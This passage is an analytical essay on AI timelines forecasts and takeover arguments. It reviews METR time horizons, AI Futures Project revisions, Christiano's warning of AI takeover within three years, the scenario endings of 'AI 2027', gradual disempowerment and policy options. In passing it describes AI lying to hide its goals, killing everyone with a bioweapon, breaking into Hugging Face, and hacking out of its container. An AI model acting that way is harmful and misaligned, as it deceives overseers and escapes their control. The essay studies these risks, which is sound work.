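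A simplified version of the first stage shows how much these settings matter. METR's early estimate gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 27 minutes at 80% success. If an automated coder needs a horizon of three working years, or about 6,000 hours, it is 13.7 doublings away. At 5.5 months per doubling, it arrives in early 2032. If one working year is enough and a doubling takes four months, the date moves to late 2029, mostly because of the shorter doubling time.

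AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that in spring 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They had new results from three models and METR's revised tasks, which gave a faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both moved their dates for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier.

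The required horizon is the weakest part of this method. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a hundred-year horizon would be needed. Those are about ten doublings apart, or nearly five years at 5.5 months per doubling. The disputed choice of a superexponential curve mattered as much. His model's date moved from 2029 to 2034 when the curve was changed to an ordinary exponential and his other settings were kept.

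### Four revisions in a year

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | around the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December revision moved the forecasts later, although AI progress hadn't slowed. With Lifland's settings, the new model's forecast for fully superhuman coding was December 2031, about five years later than the old model's January 2027. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could take over coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about a year, counting the compute needed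 for experiments added about another, and updates to other settings added the rest.

Newspapers treated the change as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, following The Guardian, reported that the end of the world would come later than expected. It quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who said that many others had pushed back their forecasts over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. Within three months, the forecast dates were moving earlier again.

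In August the group changed its method more than its dates, giving most weight to a new measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. It chose this measure because it is easier to say how large a speed-up would amount to full automation than how long a time horizon would. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That gives a date in spring 2028, close to his April forecast.

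METR then published a report, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took to mean, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%, and it had been even lower under the other forecasters' settings. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

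They tried several methods of getting a date:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the simulations that match the speed-up of 1.7 gives February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well makes the date later, because it implies slower growth than most of those simulations contain.

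The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it. The February date also depends on discarding the simulations that failed to predict an event to which the model gave less than a 4% chance. Trusting the remaining simulations assumes that the model was right and an unlikely event happened, but the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in it and reached no firm conclusion.

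The speed-up is also uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's overall pace rose by a factor of only 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, it multiplied the pace by about 1.2, no more than the forecasters assumed for May. thezvi thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction and that much of the change was overdue, since the companies had been reporting faster progress for months. But he asks whether people should be "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on Anthropic's capability chart. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

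### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026 and gave a series of public lectures in Toronto two months later. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, opens with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes for much better odds, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government action.

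*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) recounts Christiano telling Patel that his most obvious forecasting mistake had been to expect slower progress. Two developments that autumn changed his mind: AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report. He now puts the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow.

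He was already worried before the report. In a September statement quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he wrote that fully automated research could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than people had made since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The Transformer is nearly a decade old, so this would be a speed-up of more than fifteenfold. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* adds that OpenAI expected AI to be able to fully automate research within 18 months, while Christiano's estimate ranged from several months to several years.

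His estimates changed less than his tone. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, which isn't far from 4%. His estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating changed more clearly, rising from 50% to about two-thirds, though he called the data low-confidence.

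The lecture on timing relies on an analogy with mathematics. The speaker argued that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, so people should ask what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he acknowledged machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute, but said companies are investing far more in automating it. He said he has no quantitative model of takeover risk, so his three-year warning is a judgement informed by trends rather than a date calculated from a curve.

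His views on the shape of takeoff needn't have changed as much as his dates. He had always given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. If superintelligence came in 2027 and world output doubled in a single year soon afterwards, there would be no time for the four-year doubling he expected to come first, so the takeoff would be fast by his test.

### Why a panel's median is 2050

Other forecasters give dates more than twenty years later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of forecasting geopolitical questions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

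The word "every" makes this milestone very demanding, because AI reaches it only after surpassing professionals in the last remaining occupation. If AI had a 99% chance of surpassing the professionals in each of 200 occupations by 2035, and those chances were independent, it would have only a 13% chance of surpassing them in all 200 by then. A superhuman AI researcher, in contrast, has to master only one field, in which companies have plenty of data and strong reasons to try.

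Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, used an intermediate milestone. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He separately gives a 50% chance that AI will then take ten years or more to be doing even half of those jobs. He could therefore give a date in the 2040s for AI transforming office work without having changed his mind about the technology.

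Differences in wording explain only part of the gap. AI that can automate all white-collar work is a milestone about as hard as the panel's, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project give it up to a 65% chance before 2028. They assume nobody slows development down, which makes their dates earlier. They also had six more months of evidence than the panel, including METR's report. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how much of the world's work is like AI research.

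### Forecasts that were too slow

The institute's forecasters have so far been too cautious on questions whose outcomes are now known. Todd, who joined one of its panels in August 2025, compared forecasts from several groups with the results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
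| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's guesses on the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. He says he often guessed somewhere between the old trend and the faster trend of 2024, because early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster one would last. He also says he failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

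The researchers' median for mathematics was wrong by 28 years. Todd's estimate, a 7% chance by the end of 2027, was little better. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus had also argued in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, that deep learning was hitting a wall. He gave no measure or date for testing the claim, but AI has improved greatly since then, even if some of the improvement came from tools attached to the models. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data was specific enough to test, and new models passed its ceiling within months.

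Forecasters who take fast progress seriously also underestimated it. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because companies couldn't keep raising the share of compute they used for reinforcement learning. A year later, it hasn't come. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that several models in a row beat its author's expectations, and that AI systems completed easily checked programming jobs that would take people months or years.

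Forecasts of slow change in the wider economy did better. Most of the people Todd compared expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic, but thezvi (2026) points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that it was wrong for programmers in general. Todd found that company leaders were usually only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

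### Measured quantities and guessed milestones

The best forecasts extended a measured trend by a year or two and didn't assume that it would soon slow down. Forecasts of compute, task length and benchmark scores worked this way, and most of their errors underestimated the pace of progress. Forecasters introduced years of error when they had to decide what value of the measured quantity corresponds to human-level ability. Cotra was right about the importance of compute, but the date she forecast now looks decades late. Kokotajlo changed the task length he required for an automated coder by a factor of three after seeing one impressive model.

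*What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Its predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sees this as another limit on such forecasts. He argues that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so the methods that worked for technical progress will be less useful.

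The forecasts that matter most for takeoff will soon reach their target dates. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers unlikely. The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher for the end of 2027, although a deliberate slowdown would make that forecast impossible to score.

A miss would count against these forecasters, but only moderately. In *AI #194*, thezvi warns that some people will treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the whole idea was wrong, even though half of all events should come after a good forecaster's median. Suppose one person thinks there is a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, and another puts it at 5%. If none arrives, that outcome was 2.4 times as likely on the second person's view (95% against 40%). If one does, that outcome was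 12 times as likely on the first person's view (60% against 5%).

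## Why the story ends in salvation or catastrophe

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, capability charts won't show whether people are better or worse off for it, because they plot hours of human work, prediction error or points on an index. A system that designs cures could score the same on all of these measures as one that designs plagues.

Anyone who gets from a rising curve to paradise or extinction has added further premises, usually these:

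1. The leading AI system, or whoever controls it, becomes so powerful that nobody can stop it.
2. It has its final goals by then, and keeps them.
3. If those goals turn out to be wrong, people can't correct them.

Together these make the outcome permanent, though it could be mediocre. For an extreme outcome, the system's goals must also be very good or very bad for people. Bostrom argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a powerful system that doesn't care about people has a reason to take what they need and stop them from resisting. Only an aligned system, one with the goals people meant to give it, would leave them well off.

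If someone gives each of the three premises a 50% chance, the chance that all three are true is probably closer to 25% than to the 12.5% they would get by multiplying. The third premise largely follows from the first, because a system that nobody can stop can also prevent people from changing its goals.

### How speed affects the outcome

Takeoff speed matters most for whether one system gains decisive power and whether people can correct mistakes. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI software doubles in quality every six months, the lead amounts to one doubling. If it doubles every two weeks throughout those six months, the same lead amounts to 13 doublings, or a factor of about 8,000. An ordinary lead could therefore become overwhelming without any special discovery. But rivals can steal or copy software, and gaining power over other people also takes factories,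 weapons and cooperation.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), illustrate the problem of correction by imagining the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people, courts and elections don't. If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same course. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

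None of this requires a critical threshold. Steady progress is enough, if it is much faster than the institutions that have to respond.

The two sides also disagree about speed and correction when they argue in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. One comparison was between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

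LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile ones. Yampolskiy compares making AI permanently safe to writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Koçak and colleagues examined 209 conclusions about existential risk from podcast guests and found that most disagreements came from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and few from values. Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, but the finding is encouraging because evidence can change a forecast more easily than a value.

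### Where the endings come from

In Good's account, the ending depends on whether the machine is docile. His argument for an explosion, that machines would design better machines, gives no reason to expect docility and is consistent with either human survival or extinction. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The journalist James Barrat later quoted notes from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

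Kurzweil avoided the problem of control by having people merge with their machines. In *The Singularity Is Near*, tiny devices in the brain connect human thought to artificial intelligence until no clear line separates them. The superintelligence would then have our goals because it would be us. His charts of computing power per dollar don't show that this merger will happen in time, and so far it looks late. Brain implants help some paralysed people speak or move a cursor, while AI that isn't connected to anyone's brain has settled famous problems in mathematics.

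Tim Urban's 2015 essay on the blog *Wait But Why* gave many readers their first picture of the two endings. Following Bostrom, he drew every species walking along a beam. Nearly all have fallen off one side, into extinction, and none has fallen off the other, into immortality. He expected superintelligence to knock humanity off one side or the other.

Immortality might not be as permanent as extinction. A species that has cured ageing can still destroy itself in a war. If its risk of extinction were 1% a century, it would have an even chance of lasting 6,900 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. Urban's picture therefore assumes that a friendly superintelligence would permanently remove almost every other danger. It also assumes that superintelligence couldn't leave us as we are now, neither extinct nor immortal.

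The two endings of *AI 2027* share a capability curve until late 2027, and both lead to superintelligence. Researchers at OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, discover that their AI has been lying about research that could expose its goals. Company leaders and officials then decide whether to carry on. In the "race" ending they do, and the government deploys the AI throughout the armed forces and the administration. Once the AI has enough robots, it kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, outside researchers join the project and switch to a design whose written reasoning people can monitor. They build a superintelligence loyal to a small oversight committee, which uses it mostly for the public good.

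The outcome therefore depends on what a few people decide, whether the extra safety work succeeds, and how the committee behaves. AI Futures Project's *Our first project* calls even the better ending "utopia (sort of)". Scott Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, expects successful alignment to leave power with a few dozen technology oligarchs and officials, which he calls "technofeudalism".

The slowdown ending also contains a misaligned superintelligence that kills nobody. It belongs to China, has less computing power than its American rival, and accepts a share of deep space in return for cooperating. So even in this scenario, a misaligned system is deadly only if it also has decisive power.

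Yudkowsky and Soares say in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that their argument doesn't depend on speed, only on AI getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. This makes the premise about correction more important, because a slow takeoff would normally give people many failures to learn from. They answer that lessons from AI too weak to overpower us may not apply to AI that can, and that nobody would survive the first failure of an AI that strong. The point at which AI could overpower humanity is also a threshold, but it is a threshold of power relative to people, and even steady progress could cross it.

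Amodei has written at length about both endings. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes the benefits of powerful AI, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes the dangers. Both essays use the image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Quartz counted twelve times in the second. In his account, then, the same level of ability produces both outcomes.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes the difference between salvation and catastrophe to human choices, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, he has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. This is consistent with his view if the chance can fall when companies behave better. thezvi, in *On Dario’s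 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. The complaint is fair, because care protects reliably against faults that engineers know about, but much less reliably against those they haven't found.

Amodei also accuses pessimists of tacitly assuming that a powerful AI will pursue a single narrow goal. A contributor to the forum discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replies that pessimists argued carefully for this claim rather than just assuming it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are ambiguous evidence, because they were single-minded, but about a task that people had given them.

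### Futures that fit neither ending

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both endings. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without taking it over. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the changes from AI to take decades.

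A new ability has no effect on the economy until companies build products around it, people reorganise their work and regulators allow it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society has many opportunities to intervene between an AI system's development and its effects, and would still have them if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan gives the example, reported by O'Reilly, that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying users were using its reasoning models on a given day, according to figures Altman gave in 2025.

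Events in 2026 mostly support them on the economy. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the economics writer Noah Smith says he thinks machines are already smarter than people, yet finds that daily life has hardly changed. Productivity growth is healthy but unremarkable, and long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago.

The record on safety is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. The journalist Derek Thompson praised their essay but asked what would follow if it was wrong. He thinks AI's unexpected abilities in hacking and biology may justify extraordinary measures, such as banning the sale of some models. They replied in May with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. But they argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers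 or defenders gain more from AI, and that governments can help defenders by investing in resilience. For example, software companies can use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals do.

In August, Narayanan and Kapoor turned to self-improvement and found early evidence in two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, according to the list of their essays in *At a glance*. That is compatible with METR's later report that most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from people using AI as an assistant.

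But the AI companies themselves have adopted AI quickly. Their staff took up coding agents within months, and according to METR this has already sped up Anthropic's progress. An AI that acts without permission also doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. Resilience takes time as well, because defenders can prepare only for abilities that arrive gradually or that somebody has predicted. One essay on the list denies in its subtitle that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. The advice to build resilience depends on there being no such threshold about as much as the takeoff story depends on there being one.

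Other writers expect catastrophe without a takeover, which Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues described in 2025 as gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens less and often neglects them. If AI did most of the work, every government could end up in that position. Each employer would replace people because AI is cheaper, and no AI would have to rebel. By the time people wanted to reverse the process, they would have lost the bargaining power to do so. This account keeps only the premise about correction, since no single system gains decisive power and goals don't become fixed at any particular moment.

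The journalist Timothy B. Lee criticises related scenarios in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. In versions by Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, people create billions of AI systems, which slowly become richer and more powerful than their makers. Lee thinks these scenarios rest on the intuition that AI systems will be like ambitious people. Waymo's driving software, by contrast, has no long-term plans, and its state resets after every trip. Lee expects people to leave tactical decisions to AI and keep the strategic ones.

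The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems which wait for human approval will lose to faster ones that don't. Lee's answer works well for a car, because a passenger can choose a destination in a few seconds. It is less convincing in war or finance, where a rival could win while a person was still thinking. Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on ambitious AI either, since competition between the people who own the AI would be enough to cause it.

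People could also use AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials who obey them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in 2025 that AI could do the jobs of these subordinates while staying loyal to one leader. Alignment doesn't prevent this, and might make it easier.

Attempts to prevent an AI takeover can increase the risk of concentrated power. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the government combines the leading American projects to make them safer, which puts the committee in charge of everything. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees early signs of such concentration in the United States, where officials have considered restricting open-source models and have let only trusted partners use the most advanced systems. He considers the security risks real and expects the state to take more control regardless, so he wants measures that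 distribute some of the power.

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat takeover by AI and takeover by people as two of many separate challenges. Others include new weapons, the rights of digital minds, and who owns resources in space. They object to the common view that if we solve alignment, AI will solve everything else. They argue that some of these problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, and that an agreement to share power is much easier to reach before anyone has won.

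They do expect very fast change. They estimate that AI's contribution to research is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once the two are similar in size, total research effort would surge even if neither growth rate changed. Steady progress in AI could look like a fast takeoff in figures for world output for the same reason.

### Apocalypse and cinema

Some critics think the two endings come from much older stories. In 2008 Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one, where people exchange their failing bodies for better ones.

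In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to warnings of doom. Apocalyptic stories typically move from a flawed world through prophecy, suffering and mortal danger to rescue and utopia. In the AI version, a deceptive superintelligence resembles the Antichrist, and the researcher who solves alignment is the saviour. Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 failed predictions of when the world would end. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

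True stories can have the same structure, so that conclusion doesn't follow. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. A hole then appeared over Antarctica, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases, and the layer has begun to recover. The chemists were right, even though the story has a prophecy, a danger, a rescue and a happy ending.

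The record of failed predictions is a better argument, and a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of the year. But nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would contain only failures however great the danger was.

In a more systematic review, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, looking for unstated assumptions. They found many bold claims with little support, including growth models that assume acceleration and speculative calculations of tipping points. Several papers connect loss of control with consciousness. One divides the future into the periods before and after machines become self-aware, though it says they may never do so. Few papers discuss the companies, infrastructure and politics that any such future would depend on.

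This last criticism is the most useful, since a system can only gain decisive power through infrastructure that somebody builds and connects it to. The criticism about consciousness has less force against the best-known arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a system that steers the world effectively, whether or not it feels anything. Bareis and colleagues also considered only peer-reviewed papers, so they left out the books, blogs and reports that contain most of the influential arguments. Their claim that such futures can't be proved or disproved isn't true of the dated forecasts, some of which have already failed.

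Lee compares takeoff stories to films, which often depend on one moment that changes everything. He thinks the arrival of AGI has this role in the stories. His counterexample was Llama 3.1, a 2024 model for which Meta used earlier AI models in more than 30 ways to prepare the training data. AI was already helping to build its successors, yet the number of people credited rose from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. Lee expected AI's share of the work to grow without any clear moment of handover, and so far he has been right, even at Anthropic.

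He also thinks films lead people to imagine a single superintelligence. In practice, millions of customers use separate copies of a model, and a person with a good chess program can compete against another chess program. Separate copies offer this protection only if they are independent. If they all come from one training run that went wrong, the assistant someone asks for protection could have the same bad goals as the copy attacking them.

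Lee agrees that calling a prediction science fiction doesn't refute it, since self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, calls the habit of picturing AI disasters as science fiction plots the "Skynet fallacy", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. But he accepts that AI is already hacking its way out of its container, as it does in these plots.

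The cultural critics have a good explanation of why people hear so much about salvation and extinction and so little about the outcomes in between. Dramatic stories spread well whether or not they are accurate. This doesn't show that the story is false, but it does mean that the story's popularity isn't evidence for it.

### Race, pause, pace or adapt

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China also rejected the idea, calling it a "Cold War playbook". Kornbluh (2026) adds in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

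Racing makes most sense if a small lead brings decisive power, which is more likely if the first country past a threshold pulls away from the rest. It also makes sense only if the winner can control its own AI. Otherwise, the race could end as it does in *AI 2027*, where only the AI wins. If there is no threshold, a country loses far less by coming second or by taking time to be careful.

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop before building superintelligence. A threshold would make stopping more urgent, but it isn't their reason for wanting to stop. They compare waiting until AI matches people at everything to watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken when humans are halfway to the moon. Christiano, according to thezvi, now also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The main drawback of a pause is lost benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei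 (2026) thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of one a few years before doctors could cure it.

Amodei proposes that companies keep training models, but slowly enough to make them safe, and that outside evaluators check that they have done so. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports his view that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. This depends on some kind of threshold, since the extra time has to come before those levels, and nobody knows where they are. He has since proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Regulators could enforce a speed limit without knowing where the threshold is.

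The AI Futures Project wants a longer delay. Under its plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown that put off superintelligence until 2040. Companies would disclose everything except their models' parameters, and several companies in different countries would advance slowly together. That would also make it harder for any one of them to gain decisive power.

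Smith doubts that the question of an explosion should guide policy. If a threshold exists, halving the pace of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and safety research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began. He also thinks ordinary rapid progress will soon make AI superhuman in most fields even without an explosion, so it isn't clear that an explosion would be more dangerous.

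A few years matter more than Smith allows if researchers can use them to solve alignment before the explosion starts. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 10% chance of solving it in any year. Doubling the time from two years to four raises their chance of success from 19% to 34%. Smith would be right if researchers could learn what they need only from the superintelligent system itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend adapting, which works best if dangerous abilities arrive slowly enough for defenders to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want society to adapt, but to start before the explosion, because they expect too little time afterwards. They propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, developing AI tools that help governments make decisions, and starting work now on laws for digital minds and property in space. Narayanan and Kapoor see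 urgency for a different reason, warning that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience will have to resort to extraordinary restrictions, which would be more burdensome and less effective.
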